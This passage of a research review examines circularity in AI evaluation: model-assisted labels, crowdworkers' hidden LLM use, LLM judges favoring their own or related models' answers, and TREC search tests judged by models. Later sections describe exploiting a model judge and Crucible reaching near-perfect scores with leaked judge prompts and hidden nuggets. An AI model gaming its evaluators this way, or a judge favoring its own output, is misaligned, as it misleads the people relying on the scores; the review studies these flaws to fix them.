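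More accurate labels can make a test worse at ranking models, even though they are usually better for a patient database or for training a new model. In the earlier ranking example, models A and B have true accuracies of 80% and 82% and make independent mistakes on yes/no questions. If blind labelers are right 85% of the time and make their mistakes at random, A scores 71% and B 72% against their labels. Both scores are far too low, but the better model is ahead. If people instead correct A's answers and end up with labels that are 95% right, with the remaining 5% being mistakes of A's that they failed to notice, A scores 85% and B 79%. The worse model now ranks first, although these labels have a third as many errors as the blind ones.

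Some developers therefore use AI assistance only for training labels. *A CT Dataset with RECIST Measurements and Comprehensive Segmentation Masks* used AI to draft tumor outlines for its training scans, but two radiologists annotated the test scans from scratch.

### More agreement, but not necessarily more accuracy

When no independent answer key exists, researchers often judge labels by how well the labelers agree. This is reasonable if the labelers work separately, because they are unlikely to make the same mistake by chance. It isn't reasonable if they have all seen the same model suggestion, because a wrong suggestion can lead them all to the same mistake.

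Suppose two people label yes/no items, each is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They agree on 68% of the items. Now suppose both see suggestions from a model that is right 75% of the time, and each person accepts the suggestion on a random 70% of items and ignores it on the rest. They now agree on 82% of the items, though each is right only 76.5% of the time.

The model's suggestions reduce the accuracy of majority votes even more. If five labelers are each right 80% of the time without seeing the suggestions, their majority label would be right 94% of the time, because their separate mistakes tend to cancel out. If they saw the suggestions, the majority would be right only 77% of the time, hardly better than one person who sees them. Hiring more labelers would not help, since they would all lean toward the same wrong answers. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues,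 all five workers chose 8% of GPT-4's labels when they couldn't see them and 38% when the form highlighted them.

In *Retinal lesion annotation on fundus imaging*, Lepetit-Aimon, Playout and colleagues (2026) found a larger rise in agreement among eye doctors. Three senior specialists outlined signs of diabetic eye disease on 51 photographs of the retina. On average, the area marked by both doctors in a pair was 16% of the area marked by either, and 38% of the lesions were noticed by just one of the three. One of these specialists and two junior colleagues later corrected a model's outlines on 16 of the photographs, and their overlap was 71%.

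Most of that agreement came from the model's outlines that the doctors left unchanged. About 90% of the lesions in their final maps came from the model, and they adjusted only four of the 448 outlines they kept. They did reject some of its suggestions, deleting 13 of the 14 pale patches it had marked as cotton-wool spots, a type of lesion it was bad at finding. But when they relied on their own judgment, they disagreed as much as before. No two doctors added the same lesion, and only 9 of the 37 deleted lesions were deleted by more than one doctor.

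Lepetit-Aimon and colleagues had no independent key, so their results do not show whether the maps became more accurate. They also note that they did not test whether the doctors trusted the model too much, and that the change of doctors may explain some of the improvement. More consistent outlines may still be useful for training, but the 71% is weak evidence that the labels are correct, because much of it measures how often three people left the same drawing unchanged.

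### When workers bring their own model

Evaluators who pay for labels made without a model's help may unknowingly get assisted ones. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to summarize research abstracts. Using the workers' keystrokes and a program that detects machine-written text, they estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. They cautioned that language models are unusually well suited to summarizing, so the figure might not apply to other tasks.

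Later estimates vary widely, partly because the platforms differ. In the summer of 2025, Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, gave the same survey about drones and privacy to about 50 people on MTurk and 50 on Prolific, a platform designed for research. Copying, pasting and other behavior suggested that more than 80% of the MTurk group had used a language model for at least one written answer, against fewer than 10% of the Prolific group. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, looked for AI agents that complete whole surveys. Across seven platforms, the share of respondents who failed their tests ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on MTurk. Of the people who took the tests in person, 2.4% also failed, so a few of the online failures are probably false alarms.

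The share of workers who report using AI depends on the question. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a survey of Prolific workers in which about a third said they had used language models for open-ended answers, most of them only sometimes. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), 11% of 504 Prolific workers said they had ever used AI to help complete a study.

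Sehgal and colleagues also observed ChatGPT use directly, by matching the donated ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers who used it at least weekly with records of the workers' 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026. Although 68% of these workers had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, it had contributed to only 1% of the submissions, and the rate had not detectably risen over the three years. The true rate of AI use could be higher, since three-quarters of those who donated histories also regularly used other AI services. The rate for Prolific as a whole could be lower, since many workers use ChatGPT less often. A language model sorted the assisted submissions from the unassisted ones, and Sehgal and colleagues checked its classifications against people's judgments on 100 submissions.

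One assisted label in a hundred is unlikely to distort most tests. In the earlier example of two models whose true accuracies were two points apart, the weaker model appeared equally accurate only when about 6% of the labels came from it. The rates on MTurk would be more than enough to close that gap if the workers used the model under test or a closely related one. Even on Prolific, the average could be misleading, because 5% of the workers made 64% of the assisted submissions. A dataset labeled by a few dozen people might contain almost no assisted labels, or many if it included one of these heavy users.

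The usual safeguards would miss much of this. Prolific's optional detector screens only open-ended text, but about half of the assisted submissions involved ratings, multiple-choice answers and other fixed responses, the form that most labels take. Researchers approved 99.6% of assisted submissions for payment, including all 60 known to have broken an explicit ban on AI. A ban may still discourage some people. Xu and Malkin asked 50 Prolific workers not to use AI and found no sign that any of them had.

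## Do model judges favor models like themselves?

A person who corrects a model's suggestions keeps many of its mistakes. But for open-ended tasks, such as summarizing an article or giving medical advice, a language model, known as a model judge, often grades the answers without any person looking at them.

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual setups for model judges. The judge receives a criterion, such as accuracy or fluency, and one or more answers. It may score a single answer, choose the better of two or rank a longer list, with or without a reference answer for comparison. Many newer tests use a rubric, a list of separate requirements, and the judge decides whether the answer meets each one.

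Each setup can be circular. A judge that scores a single answer without a reference relies only on its own knowledge, so it may accept a mistake it would have made itself. When a judge compares two answers, it or a closely related model may have written one of them. A reference answer helps if it comes from an independent source, but not if the judge or a related model wrote it. A rubric has the same weakness if a model wrote the requirements. Even if people wrote them, the judge still decides whether an answer meets them.

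### Recognizing its own writing

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng ran the best-known early experiment, reported in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024). They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarize 2,000 news articles, then asked each model to pick the better of two summaries, one its own and one by another model or a person. Llama 2 reversed its choice 89% of the time when the two summaries swapped places, and even GPT-4 did so 25% of the time, so the researchers asked about each pair in both orders and averaged the results.

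The researchers had no human ratings of the summaries, so they compared the judges with one another. If GPT-4 gives its own summaries a 60% chance of being better than Llama 2's, a Llama 2 judge with the same standards should give its own summaries a 40% chance of being better than GPT-4's. In every pairing of models, the two probabilities added up to more than 100%, so the judges could not all have been applying the same neutral standard.

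Panickssery and colleagues suspected that the models favored their own summaries because they recognized them. Without further training, GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from others 73.5% of the time. After further training on 500 examples, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 could do so more than 90% of the time. The better a model recognized its own summaries, the more it preferred them. In another test, the researchers labeled each summary with its source and sometimes swapped the labels. On one of the two sets of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever summary was labeled as their own. The labels had no clear effect on the other set or on Llama 2.

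*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that labels identifying an answer as the judge's own or another model's still bias judges in both directions. The study covers ten newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Evaluators can avoid this problem by hiding the labels, but they cannot easily hide a model's style.

Panickssery and colleagues acknowledged that the correlation they found does not prove that models prefer their own summaries because they recognize them. A model may simply write the kind of summary it rates highly. Without knowing which summaries were better, nobody could tell how much of the preference was a mistake.

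### Maybe its answers are better

A good model should prefer its own answers to those of a worse one. If one model solves 90% of a set of math problems and another solves 50%, a perfect judge will usually prefer the first model's answers, and that preference is still correct when the judge is the first model. If good solvers are also good judges, self-preference should increase with ability even if no judge is biased. Earlier studies did find more self-preference in larger models.

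*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested this explanation with math problems, multiple-choice questions and programming tasks, where answers can be checked without a judge. Eleven models judged their own answers against those of seven others. To separate merit from bias, the researchers looked at cases where exactly one of the two answers was correct.

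The explanation fit the results for strong models well. When the largest Qwen and Llama models chose their own answer to a math problem, it was the correct one about 96% of the time. On the other two tests, the figure was between 81% and 89%. But when the largest model, Qwen2.5-72B, got a math problem wrong and the competing model got it right, Qwen2.5-72B still chose its own answer 86% of the time.

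These findings are compatible because strong models are seldom wrong when a weaker rival is right. Suppose a judge has the correct answer in 96 of 100 pairs and always votes for itself. Then 96% of its votes for itself are legitimate, even though it never compared the answers. The share of legitimate votes therefore depends more on how good a model's answers are than on how fairly it judges them. The 86% is a better measure of fairness, but it covers only a few questions, which the model found hard.

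Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, point out that the difficulty of the problems could explain apparent self-preference, because a judge that cannot solve a problem may be fooled by any wrong answer, whoever wrote it. To control for this, wherever a judge's own answer had lost to a better one, they replaced the judge's answer with another model's losing answer to the same question and asked the judge again. They counted as self-preference only the extra support the judge gave its own answer compared with the replacement.

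They reran four earlier studies this way, with 37,448 comparisons, and only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the control. However, that average includes many small models that showed no excess, while some large ones showed a substantial excess.

| Judge | Test | Average probability of choosing its own wrong answer | Excess over another model's wrong answer | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
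| Llama 3.1 8B | Math | 33% | −5 points | 129 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Multiple choice | 36% | 0 points | 145 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Math | 21% | −4 points | 50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Multiple choice | 65% | 23 points | 58 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Math | 54% | 20 points | 20 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Multiple choice | 62% | 19 points | 50 |

When judging news summaries, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were 18 to 23 points less likely to choose their own inferior summary than another model's. But GPT-5, which comes from the same company as both judges, decided which summaries were inferior. Roytburg and colleagues call for human labels to settle such cases.

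There is separate evidence that model judges are unreliable on close calls. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that even GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were inconsistent in their preferences in nearly a quarter of difficult cases. All the answers in the difficult set came from a single model, so favoritism toward the model that wrote an answer cannot explain the inconsistency.

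The control tests only whether a judge favors its own wrong answer over other wrong answers, which is narrower than what most evaluators want to know. If the judge also accepts wrong answers from models that make the same mistakes, this counts as ordinary error under the control, even though it inflates those models' scores.

### Using people to measure quality

Essays and advice have no answer key, so Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human ratings instead. Nine models answered 596 prompts, and three trained raters scored every answer on qualities such as completeness and helpfulness. The same nine models then acted as judges. In simplified form, the researchers fitted this equation to the scores:

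judge's score = judge's leniency + *b* × human score + self-bias + family bias

The number *b* measures how strongly a judge's scores follow the human ones. The self-bias term applies only to the judge's own answers, and the family term only to answers from other models in its family. Scoring every model generously raises a judge's leniency term but not its self-bias term. Having better answers doesn't raise the self-bias term either, because the human score already accounts for their quality.

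GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both favored their own outputs, and the GPT and Claude judges also favored other models from their own families. Two older Claude models showed almost no self-bias, and Llama 3 8B scored its own outputs lower, mostly for supposedly straying from the source text. The effects were small, but most average scores lay between 0.90 and 1.0, so a self-bias of about 0.02 could decide which of two leading models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ranks first.

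Even this method separates merit from bias imperfectly. All three raters agreed 81% of the time, but much of that is because most answers got high marks. After a correction for chance, their agreement was only 0.28 on a scale where 1 is perfect. If the raters missed real differences in quality, the equation would count some of the missed merit as bias. Spiliopoulou and colleagues got similar results when they replaced the human scores with the average score from judges outside the model's family. This is somewhat reassuring, though judges from different families may share preferences.

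### Rubrics and newer models

Some model judges favor their own answers even when they grade with a rubric, which should leave less room for favoritism because it replaces an overall impression with specific questions. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this on requirements that a program can check, such as whether an answer follows a formatting instruction or whether code works. When an answer failed a requirement, some judges were over 50% more likely to pass it if it was their own. For example, a judge with this bias that wrongly passes 10% of other models' failures would pass more than 15% of its own.

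The quality of the answers cannot explain this, since all of them had failed. Question difficulty might explain some of it, as it did in the experiments by Roytburg and colleagues. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations whose rubrics call for more judgment, self-preference shifted models' scores by up to 10 points. Using several judges together reduced the bias but did not remove it.

Some recent measurements find much less self-preference. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) uses GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 as judges to compare explanations of the inner workings of neural networks. On description quality, GPT-5.4 gave the GPT system 0.48, lower than the 0.58 Gemini gave it. On accuracy, each judge scored its own family's system slightly higher than the other judge did. The GPT system got 0.73 from GPT-5.4 and 0.67 from Gemini,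 and the Gemini system got 0.90 from Gemini and 0.85 from GPT-5.4.

The paper concludes that neither judge consistently favors its own family, and the systems ranked in the same order on accuracy with both judges. But Gemini's lead over GPT was 0.12 with one judge and 0.23 with the other, and a shift of this size could have changed the order of more closely matched systems. The researchers used the lower of the two judges' scores for each item, so neither judge could raise a result alone.

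The bias also appears in judges that evaluate text about images. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) reports some self-preference in every model tested, though little in GPT-4o. Judges built on Qwen models favored a related model in nine of the 12 pairings of a judge with a related model.

### When the judge's relative trained the contestant

A judge that never grades its own answers may still not be independent. Developers often train a small model on answers written by a large one, and the large model or a related model may later judge the small one. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied whether the judge then favors the small model.

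In one experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answered the same 30,000 prompts. Three copies of a small model, Mistral 7B, were then trained, one on each set of answers, and the same was done with the larger Qwen2.5-14B. The trained models were compared in pairs on two popular benchmarks, with the three models that had written the answers as judges.

Suppose GPT-4o and Gemini each judge comparisons between their two students, and each picks its own student 60% of the time. Each student then has a win rate of 60% from its teacher and 40% from the other judge, which average to 50%. Since 60 is 20% above 50, the preference leakage score is 20%.

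With the Mistral students, the score was 23.6% for the pair GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and about zero for GPT-4o and Llama. The pattern was similar with the Qwen students. The score measures how much two teachers disagree, so a zero could mean that neither is biased or that both have the same bias. A high score does not show which teacher is wrong.

Li and colleagues collected comparisons in which one answer came from a "student" model trained on GPT-4's output and people had already chosen the better answer. When GPT-4 judged these comparisons, it sometimes wrongly chose the student's answer and sometimes wrongly chose the other model's. But its error rate was 17.8 percentage points higher when people had preferred the other model's answer than when they had preferred the student's.

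The scores for the GPT-4o and Gemini students show that the leakage was weaker when the judge was less closely related to the source of the training data.

| Judge's relation to the model that wrote the training data | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The data-writing model had itself learned from the judge | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

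The judges did not seem to recognize their students' work. They identified it correctly between 30% and 53% of the time, about as good as guessing or worse. The students' answers did differ detectably, since a small program trained to tell the three students apart was right 82% of the time. When the researchers used another model to rewrite the answers in a neutral style, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Much of the advantage therefore seems to come from style, which a judge can reward without identifying the author. *Who Judges Matters* (2026), which studies panels whose members never grade their own output, examines a related explanation by recording the probability each judge assigns to an answer's wording.

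The training method also matters. When the teacher only chose between pairs of answers the student had written, instead of supplying the answers, the score was 5.2%. Evaluators can seldom use this information, because most developers do not disclose what they trained on. Geneticists have the same difficulty with meta-predictors, whose components may have learned from unpublished data.

### Different companies, the same mistakes

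Many evaluators choose a judge from a different company, hoping it will be independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined whether models from different companies make different mistakes, using answers from 71 models to 14,042 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random guessing among the three wrong options. In a second collection, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

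After controlling for accuracy and other features, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often than two from different companies, but only by about two percentage points in the first collection and seven in the second. The more accurate two models were, the more their mistakes overlapped. A Google model and a Writer model, with no publicly known connection, agreed on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

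Suppose a judge answers 80 of a benchmark's 100 questions correctly, and evaluators use its answers as the key. A weaker model is right on 60 questions, including 55 that the judge also gets right, so both are wrong on 15. If they give the same wrong answer on nine of those (60%), those nine count as correct and the weaker model scores 64. A stronger model is right on 90 questions, including 77 that the judge also gets right, so both are wrong on seven. At the same 60% rate, they share about four wrong answers, and the stronger model scores 81. The stronger model's measured lead is therefore 17 points instead of 30, and the judge would score 100.

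Kim and colleagues found this pattern when they used real models' answers as the answer key. Judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company or family, and underrated more accurate ones.

Judges don't always work this way, because reading an answer can change which answer they consider correct. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) therefore had nine models mark written answers as right or wrong without a reference answer. It used multiple-choice versions of the same questions to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to the judge. The similarity measure is zero if two models agree only as often as their accuracy would predict, and higher if they also tend to make the same mistakes.

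All nine judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves. Models similar to a good judge also tend to be more accurate, but the link between similarity and marks remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. In one case, Qwen2.5-72B wrongly ranked a small Qwen model above Llama 3.1 70B. It marked 71% of the Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of the Llama model's, but on the multiple-choice version the Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

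Goel and colleagues acknowledge that these are correlations. To show that similarity causes the higher marks, they would have to make a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable, and nobody knows how to do that reliably.

They also compared 130 models, pairing only those from different developers, and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. Errors in the tests might explain part of this, because two strong models that both give the correct answer will count as sharing a mistake if the official answer is wrong. But if the trend is real, independent judges will become harder to find as models improve. Adding more judges, or another model to check the judges' reasoning, would not solve the problem. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026) lists shared model biases among the unsolved problems of using models to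 evaluate model judges.

### Is the method circular by construction?

Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, argue that using one language model's verdict to support another's answer is circular "by construction", whether or not the judge is biased. In their view, evidence for a claim has to come from an observation, such as a database record or a sensor reading, or from a rule that someone has validated, such as a mathematical derivation. They count neither the answer nor the verdict as such evidence, and conclude that neither a better judge nor calibration can fix the circularity.

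Romanchuk and Bondar's argument is conceptual, and they present no data. It applies to systems that treat a model's verdict as an observation, and much of the conclusion follows from how they define evidence. Suppose someone asks for the factors of 8,051 and a model answers 83 and 97, which anyone can check by multiplying. By their definition, a calculator's multiplication would support the answer, but a language model's would not, however reliably the model multiplies.

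If checking an answer is easier than finding one, a judge can catch mistakes it would have made itself, and there is some evidence of this. Even Qwen2.5-72B did not back its own wrong math answers 14% of the time, which would not happen if it only compared answers with its own. Chen and colleagues also found that judges chose their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned step by step first. Roytburg and colleagues got less consistent results from step-by-step reasoning once they applied their control, and Qwen models seemed to become more biased.

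The advantage of checking has limits, because the models that solved problems best were usually also the best judges. Across the three tests by Chen and colleagues, the correlation between the two abilities ranged from 0.71 to 0.90. A judge is therefore likely to be least reliable on the questions it cannot solve, where an evaluator most needs help.

Calibration can reduce a judge's favoritism toward related models. Li and colleagues found that neither changing the instructions nor rewriting the answers reduced GPT-4's favoritism toward models trained on its outputs, but adjusting the judge's output with a separate set of examples did. The difference in error rates, measured against human choices, fell from 17.8 points to 7.3. Spiliopoulou and colleagues likewise propose subtracting the estimated bias from a judge's scores. These corrections work only if the human scores supply information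 that the judge did not have, so Romanchuk and Bondar are right that a judge cannot validate itself. A judge calibrated only against a similar model could keep every mistake the two share.

Human ratings also have problems. Feng and colleagues found that people were inconsistent on about a third of the difficult comparisons they were given. Researchers also do not always give people and models the same task. For SummEval, a widely used set of rated summaries, people compared five summaries at a time and scored their fluency from 1 to 5. Chehbouni and colleagues found that later researchers had model judges rate summaries singly or in pairs, on scales such as 1 to 3 or 1 to 100, and sometimes with a different definition of fluency. A judge may then disagree with the human ratings because the task changed, in which case calibration would correct for a bias the judge does not have.

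## What happened when search research let models replace human assessors?

Search research has tested model-made labels against human ones on an unusually large scale because it already had a system for collecting human labels. Since 1991, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), an annual program in which teams test search systems on the same documents and queries. Each team submits one or more runs, which are ranked lists of documents for every query. Human assessors read documents and label how relevant they are, and the organizers use these labels to score and rank the runs. Soboroff (2024), in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*, estimates that labeling for a typical test takes six contractors two to four weeks.

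### Pooling, an older circle

Assessors can't read millions of documents for each query, so they read only a pool of the top documents from each run. Everything outside the pool counts as not relevant. *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (2026) describes a shallow pool, made up of the top three documents from each search run and the top three cited by each sentence of a written report.

Which documents get a label depends on what the competing systems return. Suppose 20 documents are relevant to a query, but the participating systems found only 12 of them. A new system later returns ten documents, five from those 12 and five from the other eight. All ten are relevant, but the system scores 50% because the five unlabeled documents count as irrelevant. An older system that returned seven of the 12 and three irrelevant documents scores 70%. This effect, called pooling bias, penalizes systems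 for finding relevant documents that earlier ones missed.

In practice the damage is often smaller. Soboroff says that pools work well for the systems that contributed to them and, under certain conditions, for later systems too. Pooling is harder for very large collections because a query may have thousands of relevant documents.

In an experiment published in 2001, Soboroff and two colleagues set aside the assessors' labels and instead treated documents drawn at random from the pool of systems' results as relevant. The best systems then appeared to be among the worst. Two other researchers found that the random labels rewarded systems for returning the same documents as other systems, which put the best systems at a disadvantage because they, like the worst, return unusual documents.

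### The case for model labels

In *UMBRELA*, Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues (2024) presented a free tool of the same name that reproduces a labeling method from Microsoft's search engine, Bing. The tool prompts GPT-4o to grade a passage from 0 (unrelated to the query) to 3 (dedicated to the query and containing the exact answer). They used it to regrade passages from five years of TREC tests. Its agreement with the human assessors on single passages was only fair, between 0.31 and 0.37 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But its grades ranked the search systems' runs in nearly the same order as the assessors' grades did.

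Kendall's tau is the usual measure of agreement between two rankings. Suppose human labels rank four systems A, B, C, D and model labels rank them B, A, C, D. The two rankings agree on five of the six pairs of systems and disagree on one (A and B), so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Identical rankings have a tau of 1, reversed rankings −1, and unrelated rankings about 0. In the five TREC tests, tau was between 0.87 and 0.94.

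A judge can mislabel many passages and still rank systems well, because each system's score averages over many passages and dozens of queries. Mistakes that favor no particular system largely cancel out.

*A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues, 2024) then tested UMBRELA live on 77 runs from 19 teams. NIST's assessors labeled passages for 27 queries without any help. They gave about half of the passages the lowest grade, while UMBRELA gave it to only a third. The two sets of labels still ranked the runs similarly, with a tau of 0.89 on nDCG@20, which rewards runs for placing the highest-graded passages near the top of their first 20. On single queries tau averaged only 0.55, so the close match depended on averaging across queries.

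For other queries, UMBRELA removed the passages it graded 0 before the assessors saw the pool. In one version of this setup, the assessors also saw UMBRELA's grades and could change them. Both versions shrank the pool by about 40%, but neither produced a ranking noticeably closer to the fully human one than UMBRELA's labels did alone. Upadhyay and colleagues concluded that UMBRELA could replace human labels for ranking runs, and that having people work alongside it brought no obvious benefit.

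The researchers acknowledged that they couldn't afford to have two assessors label the same queries independently, so nobody knows how closely two people's rankings would have matched.

### Agreement fades among the best systems

Clarke and Dietz reanalyzed the same test in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment* (2024). They point out that a few very weak systems can raise tau, because almost any labels will put them at the bottom. Tau was 0.89 over 75 systems but only 0.51 over the top 20, where people and UMBRELA disagreed about which system was better in roughly a quarter of pairs. The model's labels were therefore least reliable among the best systems, which are the ones researchers usually want to beat when they reuse a TREC test.

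The drop alone does not show that UMBRELA was biased. The top systems had similar scores, and with only 27 queries, a second human assessor might also have ranked many of them differently. Clarke and Dietz accept that some of the differences could be noise.

Clarke's team had better evidence from a run designed to exploit the test. They collected the top documents from 15 preliminary searches, had GPT-4o grade them with a prompt similar in purpose to UMBRELA's, and ranked them mainly by the model's preferences. Even without UMBRELA's exact prompt, the run placed fifth under UMBRELA's labels but 28th under the assessors' labels.

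A model judge can improve a search system, so using one inside the system isn't necessarily cheating. Another of the team's runs used a model to reorder the organizers' baseline results, raising them from ninth place to fourth on the human labels. To see what would happen if everyone did this, Clarke and Dietz reordered every submitted run by UMBRELA's grades and scored the results with those same grades.

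| Systems compared | Tau with human ranking, original runs | Tau after every run used UMBRELA |
|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | about 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |

Most runs improved when scored with the human labels, but UMBRELA's labels greatly overstated their quality. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 on UMBRELA's labels but only 0.68 to 0.72 on the assessors'. Among the top five systems, tau was −0.40, though this reflects only ten pairs, seven of them in the wrong order.

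Circularity distorted the rankings most across the wider set of systems. Among the top 20, most of the disagreement existed before anyone reordered the results. Some of the fall to 0.63 may also have nothing to do with circularity, since giving every system the same last step makes the systems more alike and harder to rank. The inflated scores are harder to explain without circularity.

In *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges*, Meng, Mo and colleagues (2026) used eight re-rankers, programs that reorder a search engine's first results, to label passages as relevant or not. The re-rankers did better than UMBRELA in about 40% to 50% of comparisons with human labels. One of them, Rank1-14B, reproduced the human ranking of 60 runs from 2022 with a tau of 0.94 on one measure, against UMBRELA's 0.91. But when the re-rankers judged one another, they showed the self-preference found in other model judges,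 rating themselves highest and their own family next. A judge with a high tau on past runs may therefore still favor a new system built on the same model.

### Soboroff's ceiling

Soboroff objects to model-made labels even if the judging model isn't biased toward any system. In his view, searching and evaluating are the same problem, because both require predicting which documents are relevant. If a model predicts relevance well enough to produce the labels, developers should use it as the search system. And once its predictions are the labels, no system can score higher than the model itself.

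Kim and colleagues found that when judge models' own answers served as the answer key for multiple-choice questions, the judges underrated more accurate models. Soboroff expects the same in search whenever a better model comes out, because some of its improvement will come from output that differs from the old model's.

The same is true of human labels, as Soboroff himself says. He regards "superhuman" scores on benchmarks of this kind as measurement error. He prefers human labels because search systems are supposed to understand documents and needs as well as people do. In practice, the model that makes the labels is also probably a component of many competing systems, whereas a human assessor isn't one of the competitors.

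An evaluator can still rank systems that fall below the ceiling. A better system that matches 80% of the model's choices will rank above a weaker one that matches 60%. As with other labels taken from a competitor, the ranking fails if the weaker system shares enough of the model's mistakes.

Soboroff would still let a model make the labels if it had more information than the systems under test, for example because developers had trained it on human labels for the same queries. He would also let a model check an assessor's work for mistakes. He co-wrote the 2024 study that recommended UMBRELA, and that study cites his paper as the contrary position.

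Human labeling continued at TREC after the dispute. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reports that people graded relevance in the 2025 test, and that teams could submit automatic labels as a separate task. A year later, UMBRELA was openly used both in a system being tested and in the official evaluation. *DM-Lab at TREC 2026 RAG* (Irankhah, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2026) describes a search system in which UMBRELA grades from two small models had about half the weight in a document's initial score. The official evaluation counted a document as relevant if its UMBRELA grade was 2 or higher.

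The test still wasn't easy to beat, since on average only 45.5% of the documents the system submitted were relevant by the official grades. Copying a judge's prompt does not reproduce its labels if the underlying model is different. On practice queries, one of the two small models gave 76% of documents a grade of 2 or higher, compared with 49% for GPT-5.5.

### What is it worth to know the evaluation's secrets?

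In many newer TREC tests, systems write an answer with citations instead of listing documents. To score these answers, evaluators list the key facts that a good answer should contain, called nuggets. These are often written as questions with their correct answers. A person or a model then checks which nuggets each system's answer covers.

Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Insider Knowledge*, measured how much a system could gain by knowing how such an evaluation works. Their system, Crucible, writes its own list of nuggets, finds sentences in the documents that address them, and assembles those sentences into a report. They tested it on 19 report requests using Auto-ARGUE, a model judge that checked the reports against nuggets people had written without a model's help.

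Crucible first received the judge's prompts, so it could discard any sentence whose citation the judge would reject. This raised its citation score by 18% to 20%. It then received the hidden nuggets in place of its own, and the share of nuggets it covered rose by 44% to 59%. With both, Crucible could score between 0.97 and 0.99 on every measure.

The last result shows the worst case rather than what happens now, because any system that has the answer key should score close to 1. The more realistic danger is that a system will guess the nuggets. Without any leak, Crucible generated a question about how much a court had ordered Bayer to pay Dewayne Johnson, and the same question was on the hidden list. Guessing should be even easier when a model has drafted the official nuggets.

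It is unclear how much of the gain was undeserved, because no assessors scored the reports. Dietz and colleagues informally compared two of the reports and could not agree on which had more relevant facts, though one team member trusted the citations more in the version made with inside knowledge. At TREC 2025, filtering citations in this way raised the automatic citation score from 0.83 to 0.99, and the team's methods all scored between 0.97 and 0.99. In another part of TREC, where people checked the citations, the team's methods scored from 0.59 to 0.80. The tasks were different, so the gap isn't a clean measure of inflation, but the human scores still showed differences between methods that the automatic scores rated nearly the same.

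Dietz and colleagues recommend keeping nuggets and prompts secret, and running tests on platforms where developers cannot see them.

### Does a judge from another family help?

If a model has to write the nuggets, evaluators could at least choose one that the competing systems don't use. *DoGMaTiQ* tests this on 59 systems from TREC 2025, ten of which used Crucible running on Llama. Its method has a model write questions and answers from retrieved documents, merges duplicates, and keeps the best 20 for each topic.

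When Llama wrote the nuggets, the ten Crucible systems scored much higher relative to the other systems than they did with human-written nuggets. This advantage disappeared when Claude wrote them. The system ranking from Claude's nuggets also matched the ranking from human-written nuggets much more closely, with a tau of 0.73 compared with 0.32 for Llama's.

Some of that difference may come from nugget quality, since Llama's nuggets were less tailored to the person asking. The protection also works only while competitors don't use the evaluator's model. *DoGMaTiQ* predicts that Crucible would gain a similar advantage from Claude's nuggets if it ran on Claude.

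The comparison also used a model to check the reports against both the human-written and the automatic nuggets. When people did all the work for the reference ranking, Claude's advantage nearly vanished.

| Who wrote the nuggets (a model checked the reports) | Tau with the fully human ranking |
|---|---|
| People | 0.578 |
| Claude | 0.505 |
| Llama | 0.505 |

On a version of tau that gives more weight to the top systems, Claude's nuggets scored 0.38 and Llama's scored 0.29. Even human-written nuggets scored only 0.59. Using a different model family removed a visible distortion, but the automatic ranking still did not closely match the human one.

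### People write the criteria, models match the text

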